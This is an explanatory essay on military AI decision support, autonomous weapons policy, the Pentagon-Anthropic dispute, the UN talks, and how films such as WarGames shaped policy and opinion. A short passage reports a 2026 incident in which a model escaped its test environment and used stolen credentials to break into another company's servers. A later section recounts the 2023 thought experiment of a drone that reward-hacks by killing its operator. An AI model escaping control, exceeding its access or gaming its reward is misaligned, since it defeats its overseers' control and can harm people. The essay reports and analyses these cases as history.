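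Deference is therefore harmful only when the advice is worse than the person's own judgement. Take a yes-or-no decision that an officer gets right 80% of the time alone, and assume that the officer and the tool make their mistakes independently. If the officer gives way in two-thirds of disagreements, the share of correct decisions is

pq + d(1 − p)q + (1 − d)p(1 − q),

where p is the officer's accuracy, q is the tool's, and d is how often the officer gives way. A tool that is right 95% of the time in exercises raises the officer's accuracy to 90%. If the tool's accuracy drops to 60% against a real enemy and the officer keeps the same habit, accuracy falls to 67%, which is worse than working alone. Successful exercises could build exactly that habit.

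A staff can make officers record their own judgement before they see the tool's, and exercises can include deliberate errors so that officers practise rejecting bad advice. Both measures take time, and a unit in a hurry is likely to drop them first.

### When approval becomes routine or disappears

Routine approval is hard to detect from outside, because an officer who approves 98% of recommendations may be careless or may be receiving good recommendations. A better measure is how often officers reject bad recommendations planted as a test. No armed force has published such figures for a real targeting staff. The accounts of Lavender are the main evidence that approval in war can become a formality, but the Israeli denial applies to them too.

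Armed forces have also openly delegated the decision to attack. Warship guns, the Patriot and the radar-hunting Harpy drone can all fire or dive on a target without further approval. The most advanced learned agents haven't had that authority in public tests. In Sweden's Gripen trials, for example, the pilot kept that decision. Command software may also lead to delegation, since Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors already sell tools that assign tasks to drones automatically and propose kill chains to soldiers.

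There is a strong case for delegating decisions to machines in some situations. A missile that appears 25 kilometres away, travelling at 300 metres per second, will hit a ship in 83 seconds, and a crew that has to discuss each missile may lose the ship when ten arrive together. If the enemy jams the link through which a drone receives permission to act, the drone can only give up or carry out its last instruction. Machines can also go where a soldier would probably die, and a commander whose troops aren't in danger may be able to wait longer before firing.

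These arguments are weaker for planned strikes. A bridge will usually still be there in an hour, so saving 20 minutes of review rarely justifies removing the reviewer. The law of war also requires judgements that depend on context, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, or whether a soldier is surrendering. A tired officer can get these judgements wrong, but a software error can affect every drone that runs the same software, and an enemy can look for ways to trigger it. Two automated forces could also react to each other before either government understood what was happening. And a government may start a war more readily if it expects to lose few soldiers.

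There is a good case for automatic defence against missiles, a reasonable one for a drone that keeps following a target its pilot chose, and a poor one for automatically approving a list of buildings that a planning tool has produced. But a force that buys software for missile defence can easily find uses for it in approving such lists.

### The Pentagon's strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

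The January strategy pushes the whole department to adopt AI faster. Exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI and autonomy may have their funding reviewed. The strategy doesn't say whether the feedback loops planned for Ender's Foundry would carry lessons, software or live targeting data. Hegseth also ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts within 180 days, by early July.

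Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department didn't want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, but that a company couldn't dictate how it made operational decisions. The public dispute was therefore about who sets the limits, and it didn't reveal a particular autonomous weapon that Claude was going to control.

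In February the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Two courts have since ruled differently on two designations made under different laws. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on 26 March, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that in August she found the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the department's views on AI. But a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work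 the department considered authorised.

President Trump had already addressed that fear in June with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. No commander would want a supplier to be able to switch off a tool during a battle. But the rule also prevents suppliers from enforcing limits on use after delivery, leaving that to the government's own rules.

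The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (May 2026) reported that some of the unease is inside the armed forces. In 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI could help with nuclear decisions but must never make them.

The department is meanwhile creating a headquarters for drones and robots. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the new command is due to begin work by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon plans to propose a commander by 7 January. The memo, dated 30 November, tasks the command with building cheap unmanned forces in large numbers. Despite its name, the command could do much of this with drones that people steer, so its creation isn't evidence that the Pentagon has delegated more firing decisions to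 machines.

### What the American rules cover

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), published as Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. It also requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, controls that operators can understand, and a way to deactivate the system. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request instructions.

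Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. An existing weapon counts as new if it is adapted to select its own targets, or if changes to its algorithms, targets or setting take it outside its original approval. An update that let a guided drone choose a new target after losing its link should therefore trigger a review.

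The exceptions are wide. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at incoming weapons don't need senior review, and neither do semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. The directive's glossary allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find, identify and prioritise possible targets as long as an operator makes the selection. It sets no minimum time or effort for that selection. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. The Pentagon wouldn't discuss the review of any particular weapon when DefenseScoop (2023) asked, so outsiders can't tell how often officials have refused approval.

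The directive's most important exclusion for planning tools is for autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It therefore doesn't cover a wargame or a separate program that recommends targets, unless officials treat the targeting program as part of the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. This would close the gap, but without a carefully drawn boundary it could also require weapon-level reviews of ordinary mapping and messaging software.

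Trump's June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. The department doesn't appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide. Just Security argues that the directive needs clearer definitions but not a complete overhaul.

Congress may also write parts of the policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee approved a draft in June that covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons. The draft would require human supervision, a way to intervene, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central record of failures and near misses. It would ban the use of AI in deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not in choosing nuclear targets. The House committee's version is vaguer and leaves more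 to the Pentagon. Liang also notes that the Pentagon's independent testing office, which would have to check many of these systems, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires member states to review whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy. Klaudia Klonowska, a legal scholar, has argued that "means or method" can include decision-support software that shapes how forces attack. States haven't agreed on this interpretation. If they did, a targeting tool would need a review before use, and probably another after a major change of model. That would be hard to reconcile with a 30-day deadline for new models.

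| Rule | Drone that selects its own targets | Tool that ranks real targets for officers | Wargame used only for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Covered, usually with senior review | Covered only as part of a weapon system | Not covered |
| Article 36 legal review | Covered | Disputed | Not covered |
| Law of war | Governs its use | Governs the people who act on its advice | Doesn't apply |
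| June 2026 presidential memorandum | Covered | Covered | Covered, in general terms |
| Senate committee's draft | Covered if enacted | Probably covered if enacted | Unclear |
| UN description of September 2026 | Covered, but not binding | Outside it if people approve each target | Outside it |

The presidential memorandum has the widest reach because it applies to all AI that national security agencies adopt. It requires systems to be reliable and controllable but doesn't specify how carefully an officer must check a recommendation. Most of the detailed safeguards apply only once a system counts as a weapon, after the stages at which a planning tool gains its influence.

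### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Before the November 2026 review conference, many of them wanted to start negotiating a legally binding protocol and finish by 2028.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. A clear majority had supported it early in the week. By Thursday evening, the draft contained alternatives to both "negotiate" and "protocol". On Friday the wording became a "framework protocol", and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia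 objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

Løvold, who strongly favours a treaty, accuses the United States of helping to weaken the text but is more specific about Russia. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, likewise reports that the members couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The outcome keeps the talks going but creates no new duty for any armed force.

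States also disagree about how much human control to require. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares several standards. Forty-two states called for "meaningful human control" in 2025, while NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and British policy to "appropriate human oversight". Officers who approve each target in 20 seconds might meet the looser standards but fail the strictest, depending on what information they had and whether they could realistically refuse. The September description of autonomous weapons doesn't settle this, because it covers whether a person intervenes but not how well.

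Even an agreed standard would be difficult to verify. Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and the two looked alike from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show whether a drone's software will wait for permission, and an owner could change the software after inspectors left. Records of each attack would help, but only if the state let outsiders see them.

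Supporters of binding rules may now try to negotiate outside the convention, as governments did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Russia couldn't veto such a treaty, but it could refuse to join, as it did with the landmine ban. China and the United States also stayed out of that ban.

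## Machine war in film and fiction, and its use by governments

Most of the famous stories about machines at war are older than language models and learned fighter controllers, and several are warnings about dangers unlike those armed forces now face. Governments have still taken an interest in them. A US president asked his most senior general whether the plot of one film could really happen, and defence ministries have paid authors to write new stories. Evidence that such stories changed a particular decision is much harder to find.

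### What six stories assume

In "A Taste of Armageddon", a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*, two planets fight their war entirely by computer. The computers calculate each attack and its casualties, and the people on the casualty list have 24 hours to report to a disintegration chamber. Both planets accept this because their cities stay standing. Captain Kirk destroys one planet's war computers so that its leaders have to choose between a real war and peace.

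In *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones that became a film in 1970, the United States gives a computer complete control of its nuclear missiles. The computer discovers a Soviet counterpart and links up with it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles until the governments restore it.

*The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels are about Skynet, a military computer network. ABC11's *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026) retells Skynet's history from the second film. Skynet takes over strategic defence on 4 August 1997 and becomes self-aware on 29 August. It then attacks Russia to provoke a counterstrike on the United States, and three billion people die.

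In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager uses a home computer and a telephone line to break into NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. He starts what he thinks is a game called Global Thermonuclear War. Officers see simulated Soviet missiles on their screens and prepare to retaliate, while NORAD's computer searches for the launch codes so that it can finish the game. The boy gets it to play noughts and crosses against itself, and every game is a draw. It then simulates every nuclear war it can, finds that nobody wins any of them, concludes that "the only winning move is not to play", and stops.

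Ender, the boy commander in *Ender's Game*, destroys the enemy's home planet in what he believes is his final exam. The adults have lied to him because they think a commander who knew the truth would hold back.

In *Slaughterbots*, a short film that campaigners against autonomous weapons released in 2017, palm-sized drones recognise faces and kill with a small explosive charge. People choose the victims, and no machine has plans of its own. The danger is that the drones are cheap and the attackers are hard to trace.

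| Work | One machine mind | Conscious machine | Sudden revolt | Simulation confused with war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A Taste of Armageddon" | No | No | No | No, both sides know what it is |
| *Colossus* | Yes, once the two computers join | Apparently | Yes | No |
| *The Terminator* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *WarGames* | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes, officers take a game for an attack |
| *Ender's Game* | No | No | No | Yes, the player takes a war for a game |
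| *Slaughterbots* | No | No | No | No |

The systems in use are separate programs and bear little resemblance to a single mind. Israel's Gospel, which ABC11 dates to early 2021, sorts through intelligence and suggests targets for strikes. It is separate from Lavender, and neither is related to the software that flies an American drone. The nearest real equivalent is a shared supplier, because if ten headquarters rely on the same language model, all ten have its faults.

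None of these dangers requires a conscious machine. The Harpy drone hunts radars without any awareness. An official who expected the danger to begin when a machine "wakes up" could easily fail to notice that staff had stopped reading the target files.

A machine revolt like Skynet's is harder to dismiss than it was a year ago. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. ABC11 reports that some people began to call 22 July "Skynet Day". The model had no weapons, and the incident can be explained without assuming that it was self-aware or saw humanity as an enemy. But it got past limits set by its makers, which is the part of the Skynet story that should worry military buyers.

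People have mistaken simulations for real attacks, as in *WarGames*, but there is no known case of a commander who fought real battles while believing they were practice, as in *Ender's Game*. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes. Ars Technica's *WarGames for real* (2015) describes a later scare, in 1983, when Soviet leaders were using a KGB computer model to estimate the risk of a surprise attack and may have feared that a NATO exercise was cover for one. Historians disagree about how close that scare came to war.

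The *Star Trek* planets would have had trouble agreeing on which combat model to use. Lanchester's two laws give very different results for the same battle, so each planet would want the model that favoured its own forces, and the losing side could still refuse to accept the result. No real enemies have agreed to settle a war this way. The episode is closer to current practice when it shows people treating a computer's list of names as final, as the Israeli officers quoted by +972 alleged happened with Lavender.

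The computer in *WarGames* learns by a crude form of self-play, and its conclusion depends on how the simulator scores a war. Suppose both sides start with 100 cities, and a surprise attack leaves the attacker with 30 and the victim with 10. If the score is the attacker's remaining cities minus the victim's, attacking first earns 20 points, and an agent trained by self-play will learn to attack. If the score is the change in the number of one's own cities, the same attack loses 70 points, and the agent will learn to avoid it. The film's computer displays "WINNER: NONE" after each simulated war, so its programmers must have given it a rule that a ruined country hasn't won. Payne's nuclear tournament had no such rule, and its models used nuclear weapons in most games.

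*Slaughterbots* comes closest to the small attack drones in Ukraine, although soldiers there still mark the target or the area, and the drones are generally much bigger than the film's. The film leaves out most defences against drones. Both armies in Ukraine jam drones and hang nets over roads, which would stop some of the film's drones too.

### *WarGames* and the 1984 security directive

Of these works, *WarGames* has the best claim to have influenced a government. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls it one of the best examples of science fiction "directly influencing policy in Washington". The policy was National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which Ronald Reagan signed on 17 September 1984 to protect government computers and communications.

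Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, while researching their script for *WarGames*. Lasker recalls in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies* that they asked whether an outsider could get into NORAD's computers. Ware said yes, because some staff left a way in so they could work from home at weekends. The general in charge at NORAD liked the script's message that people should stay in control of nuclear weapons, and told the writers that the Pentagon kept pressing him to speed things up by taking people out of the process.

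Lasker's parents had been friends of the Reagans, so he arranged a screening through Nancy Reagan. The White House's official log, *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), shows that the couple watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after its release.

The main source for what happened next is *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war by the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016). On 8 June, Reagan described the plot to a room of officials and members of Congress and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think". According to the extracts printed in MEL Magazine, the question led to fifteen months of memos, studies and working groups that ended in NSDD-145.

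The records fit the first half of this account reasonably well, and Reagan probably did ask the question. The official log lists a 44-minute meeting with congressional leaders on the morning of 8 June, about an economic summit and arms talks with the Soviet Union. Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day mentions missile defence, the arms talks and a champion basketball team but not the film, though the entry is only one paragraph long, so the omission is weak evidence against the story. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with the Reagans, also remembers the president bringing it up with members of Congress. Hertzberg, in *The Child Monarch*, a review of Lou Cannon's biography of Reagan, writes that the president "couldn't stop talking about" the film.

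The link from the question to the directive is less certain. The best evidence for it is that Donald Latham, who answered the question, was also the main author of NSDD-145, according to Kaplan. Vessey had passed the question to Latham, a Pentagon official and former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones.

But the drafting papers give the project a different origin. A CIA routing sheet of 7 September 1983 is attached to an early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). According to the sheet, a National Security Council staff member had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, twelve weeks after the screening, and worked from an NSA draft. Neither the sheet nor the attached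 draft mentions the film or a question from the president.

This early draft already contained much of the final policy. It described information systems as "inherently vulnerable to interception, unauthorized electronic access, and related means of technical exploitation". A year later, the signed directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), called them "highly susceptible" to nearly the same list of threats. The draft also included the steering group, the interagency committee and the NSA's leading role. So if the film shaped the contents, it did so in the first three months, and officials spent most of the following year getting other departments to agree.

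The routing sheet does give some support to the case for the film. In it, the CIA official wrote that including computers "significantly changes the scope" of the old telecommunications policy. Reagan had asked about computers, so his question may be why they were added. But the NSA had its own reasons to add them. In the November 1983 memo *Computer Security Within NSA*, the agency's director, Faurer (1983), told staff that the Defense Department had set up a computer security centre inside the agency just over two years earlier. He said the recent wave of publicity made it "an opportune time" to restate his commitment to that work.

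The publicity was also about real break-ins. That summer the FBI caught the 414s, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. The government's concern about computer security was much older than the film or the break-ins. *Notes on the Evolution of Computer Security Policy in the US Government* (Warner, 2015) begins the history in 1965. If the Pentagon had opened a computer security centre in 1981, The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously* can't be right to trace the government's serious interest in cybersecurity largely to the film.

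The directive was hard to issue even with Reagan's interest. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, spoke to officials who had written it. In *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive (NSDD) 145*, Reed (1985) told a House subcommittee that the Defense Department had developed the directive and that getting it issued had been "an uphill struggle". That could mean the film made little difference, or that the directive would have failed without Reagan's interest.

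NSDD-145 made the director of the NSA the national manager for the security of government computers and communications. It also set up a committee of officials to write detailed rules. Reed described this committee to Congress as an existing body with 22 members, ten of them from the Defense Department, although MEL Magazine says privacy concerns prevented it from ever forming. Privacy concerns did undo another part of the policy, after Representative Jack Brooks of Texas objected to giving a secret military agency influence over civilian computers. The resulting bill, set out in the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), gave the National Bureau of Standards the job of writing standards for most civilian government systems. Reagan signed it in January 1988.

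*WarGames* warned mainly about giving computers control of nuclear launches. Early in the film, officials replace the officers who launch missiles with a computer because some of them refused to turn their keys in a drill. NSDD-145 is about keeping intruders out of computers and communications, and its published text doesn't require a person to make any decision about nuclear weapons. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, told MEL Magazine that the film led both superpowers to take systems offline and put more people in the loop. He gave no evidence for this, and the directive contains none.

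*WarGames* most likely led a president to ask about a problem that specialists already knew about, and gave them a better chance of being heard. The film may have hastened the new policy or widened it to include computers. It didn't create the government's concern, and the NSA's role in the directive reflected work the agency already did. A memo from the summer of 1983 connecting Vessey's inquiry to the drafting group would make the case for the film's influence much stronger.

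The film resembled the policy partly because Ware had been warning the Defense Department about intruders for years before he advised the writers. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, uses the term "WarGames Effect" for cases where experts help to make a frightening film so that people will take their concern seriously. A film and a policy may therefore agree because both came from the same expert.

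There is clearer evidence of the film's influence on Congress. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that members watched clips from it at committee hearings, where it was described as a realistic picture of the threat. Congress passed the first federal laws against hacking in 1984 and expanded them in 1986. Lawmakers certainly used the film to make their argument, although the Milwaukee hackers had also given them a real case to address.

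### Other films Reagan saw

Writers have credited science fiction with inspiring a far bigger Reagan policy, the Strategic Defense Initiative. Critics nicknamed this plan to shoot down Soviet missiles "Star Wars". *On Science Fiction and Warfare* (2018), an article from the Estonian research institute ICDS, says that science fiction writers who advised Reagan inspired the initiative. Hertzberg points to its resemblance to *Murder in the Air*, a 1940 film in which Reagan played an agent protecting a ray gun that could bring down aircraft. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because many people had thought of shooting down missiles, and the US Army had been working on it since the 1950s.

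A more specific claim comes from Colin Powell, who worked closely with Reagan as his last national security adviser. According to Powell, Reagan's offer to share the technology with the Soviet Union was inspired by *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, a 1951 film in which a visitor from space tells humanity to stop quarrelling. But the United States never shared the technology, so the film would at most have influenced an offer.

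Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October gives better evidence of a film's effect on him. After watching *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas, he wrote that it "left me greatly depressed", but the entry records no decision. Weinberg insists that Reagan formed his opinions on nuclear weapons long before he saw these films, and a column in The Washington Times (2018) likewise says that *WarGames* reinforced his views without changing them.

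Officials since Reagan have continued to mention films. ICDS quotes Sir Andrew Pulford, then head of the Royal Air Force, as saying that "a Terminator 2-type world" in which machines decide for themselves was "undoubtedly coming". Barack Obama admitted that he sometimes dreamed of sending Iron Man on counterterrorism missions. These remarks don't establish whether either man would have bought or banned anything different without the films.

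### Fiction written for planners

Some armed forces now commission fiction. In 2019 France's defence innovation agency announced Red Team Défense, a group of novelists, scriptwriters and illustrators who would imagine threats to the country between 2030 and 2060. In one of their scenarios, people driven from their homes by climate change form a pirate nation. In another, citizens see the world through personalised digital filters, and the army struggles to evacuate a city because its inhabitants can't agree on what is happening. The defence ministry published some of the scenarios and kept others secret.

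The best-known American version is the work of the political scientist Peter Singer and the novelist August Cole. Their novel *Ghost Fleet* (2015) describes a war in which China disables American forces partly through tampered microchips, and the US Navy has to bring old ships back into service. Hundreds of endnotes link the novel's inventions to real research. Singer and Cole call this approach "useful fiction" and have since written for military clients. In 2023 the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory published eight of their short stories as *Stories from Tomorrow*, to help its staff think about technologies such as AI.

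These projects appeal to planners because writing a story exposes practical problems that a forecast can miss. A forecaster might write that a future force will depend on its data links. An author who follows a lieutenant through the morning when the links fail soon discovers that somebody must decide who carries the messages. Stories are also much cheaper than wargames, and a busy general may have time to finish one.

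No public account seems to identify a purchase, a plan or a rule that one of these stories changed. ICDS praises *Ghost Fleet* for teaching readers about weapons research but doesn't credit it with any decision. The Pentagon named a programme of unmanned ships Ghost Fleet Overlord, which many people take as a tribute to the novel, but sailors had long used "ghost fleet" for ships in reserve, and the name doesn't show that the novel led anyone to start the programme. The Pentagon also already knew about the danger from tampered microchips by 2015, so a later policy against them could have come from the same reports that Singer and Cole had read. The secret French scenarios may have had effects that outsiders can't see. Grierson's 1905 wargame, by contrast, exposed a specific error in the shipping plans.

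Detailed stories can also mislead planners. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because every case of it is also a case of the first:

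P(invasion and break) ≤ P(break).

Yet the second group's estimates were about three times as high. A good novelist adds convincing details like the invasion throughout a story, and each one makes the story less probable but easier to believe. This matters more when planners use a story to decide what to prepare for than when they use it to find weaknesses.

Testing whether useful fiction works wouldn't be difficult. A defence ministry could give a story to half of its planning teams and a plain report with the same facts to the other half. Officers who didn't know which version each team had read could then compare the plans.

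### The drone that killed its operator

In 2023 a hypothetical story about a military simulation spread around the world as a report of a real test. It began at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23 and 24 May, where Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, was a speaker. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) covered the conference for the society in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*.

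Hamilton described a drone assigned to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. It earned points for each site, but a human operator had the final say and sometimes refused permission. The drone therefore killed the operator. When its trainers took away points for that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to reach it. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes Hamilton as saying "We trained the system", so listeners understandably thought this had happened.

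The society's report called the episode "one simulated test", in a passage that Willison (2023), a software developer, copied onto his blog on 1 June. According to Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone*, the passage was headed "Is Skynet here already?", so the report had made the comparison with *The Terminator* before newspapers took up the story. They soon added their own comparisons, and Aviacionline wrote that the episode seemed to confirm the forecasts of *Terminator* and *The Matrix*.

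That Thursday evening, the Air Force denied running any such test. The society published a correction on Friday 2 June, as reported in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI in conflict*. Hamilton now said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, adding that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

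No evidence of a real test has emerged since. Hamilton was right that the behaviour is plausible, since it would be a case of reward exploitation, but a drone could learn it only in a simulator that let it kill the operator and keep scoring points. A real test would have shown that somebody had built such a simulator and that an agent had found the loophole, which a thought experiment cannot show.

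The headlines also got the cause wrong. In Hamilton's version, the drone pursues points that its trainers assigned badly, a mistake an engineer can look for and correct. It doesn't hate people or become self-aware. "Skynet" suggests a machine with its own reasons for killing and leaves out the trainers. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023) reproduces the society's correction in full, but its title still presents the killing as fact.

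## What fiction does to public opinion and treaty talks

A film about killer robots could give people words for autonomous weapons, get journalists and voters to notice them, or change how many people oppose them. It could also lead people to watch for humanoid robots while armies buy software that ranks targets. The evidence is good for some of these effects and almost absent for the rest, but people who argue about the films often treat them all as a single effect.

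Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018) quotes the political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave, who argue that people build "synthetic experiences" from what they read and watch, and that these affect how they understand politics and act in it. Audiences, they argue, don't neatly discard the fiction and keep the facts. For example, someone who has seen *The Terminator* but never a military robot has only synthetic experience of such robots. The theory is plausible, and autonomous weapons are one of the few issues on which researchers have tried to test it.

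### Words and headlines

Fiction has supplied language for speeches and headlines about autonomous weapons, but not for the legal text. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the US military, called the question of whether to build weapons that decide to kill the "Terminator conundrum". In December 2021 CNBC reported that UN talks to ban "slaughterbots" had collapsed, naming the weapons after the campaigners' 2017 film. The Brussels Times still used "killer robots" in its headline about the November 2026 agreement. The description that the UN expert group adopted in September 2026 uses none of these words.

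Judging whether fiction also drew attention to the issue requires knowing who used the imagery and when. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, studied the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that began work in April 2013. Her article *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) draws on interviews with leading campaigners and her observation of campaign events. *The SkyNet factor* (2014), published by Good Authority, gives a shorter account.

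According to Carpenter, journalists were illustrating stories about military robots with *Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* references as early as 2007, six years before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began. In 2009 a group of scientists and philosophers formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and asked established disarmament groups for help. Those groups refused because of the hype, worried that people would dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse them of whipping up Hollywood fears.

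If that is right, it is the clearest known case of fiction affecting a decision about autonomous weapons, and the effect was to hold back the people who wanted a ban. The disarmament groups may also have had other reasons. Many had just spent years on the 2008 treaty against cluster bombs, and in 2009 autonomous weapons were mostly hypothetical. But Article 36, the first organisation to call for a ban, was still defending itself in its opening statement, which conceded that "some may dismiss the development of autonomous military robots as 'science fiction'".

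The campaigners eventually adopted the name that journalists were already using. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, explained the choice with a line from *Game of Thrones* about wearing an insult as armour. He advised mentioning science fiction up front and then moving on to the real world.

Carpenter observed this in May 2014, when delegates from 87 countries met in Geneva for the first meeting of experts on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. She reports that no campaigner mentioned *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* in arguments on the floor. The speakers who mentioned them were defending the weapons and wanted to make their critics look hysterical. One invited expert, Nils Melzer, began his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" instead of "demonizing" the technology. Outside the room, *The Wall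 Street Journal* printed "Judgment Day for Killer Robots" above a still from *RoboCop*, and Reuters used a picture from *The Terminator*. The campaign itself used a logo of gears and crosshairs and a friendly robot mascot called David Wreckham.

The campaign did not avoid science fiction quite as much as this suggests. The bibliography of Carpenter's 2016 article lists two 2014 pieces by the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham. The campaign's website carried "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", and Human Rights Watch published "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Carpenter points out that editors usually choose the headlines of opinion pieces, but that hardly excuses a headline on the campaign's own website. Her main finding, that the press used the imagery more freely than the campaigners did, still looks right for those years.

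In November 2017, campaigners showed the short film *Slaughterbots* at the UN in Geneva, and it drew millions of views online. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons had commissioned the film, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had helped to make it. It showed people using drones to kill, rather than machines rebelling. Paul Scharre, who had led work on the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, objected that the film left out defences against drones and that a treaty between governments wouldn't stop terrorists. Russell and his colleagues replied that a treaty could stop factories from producing such weapons by the million. This argument was more useful than most arguments about *The Terminator* because both sides were discussing a weapon that somebody might build.

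### Changing the label and the order of the questions

In May 2013, a few weeks after the campaign's launch, Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons through the polling company YouGov. She reported on the politics blog Duck of Minerva that 55% of respondents opposed the weapons, including nearly 40% of all respondents who were "strongly opposed". Another 26% were at least somewhat in favour, and 18% weren't sure. She also found that 53% supported a campaign to ban the weapons.

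The survey also contained a test of the charge that campaigners were frightening people with a name. Half the sample answered a question in dry military language about weapons, and the other half answered one about "lethal robots". A second question referred either to "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" or to the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". Carpenter wrote on Duck of Minerva that the wording had almost no effect, and that what difference there was fell within the margin of error. With 500 people in each half, that margin is about

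1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.062,

or six percentage points. The label therefore can't account for most of the opposition, but it could have added three or four points without anyone being able to tell.

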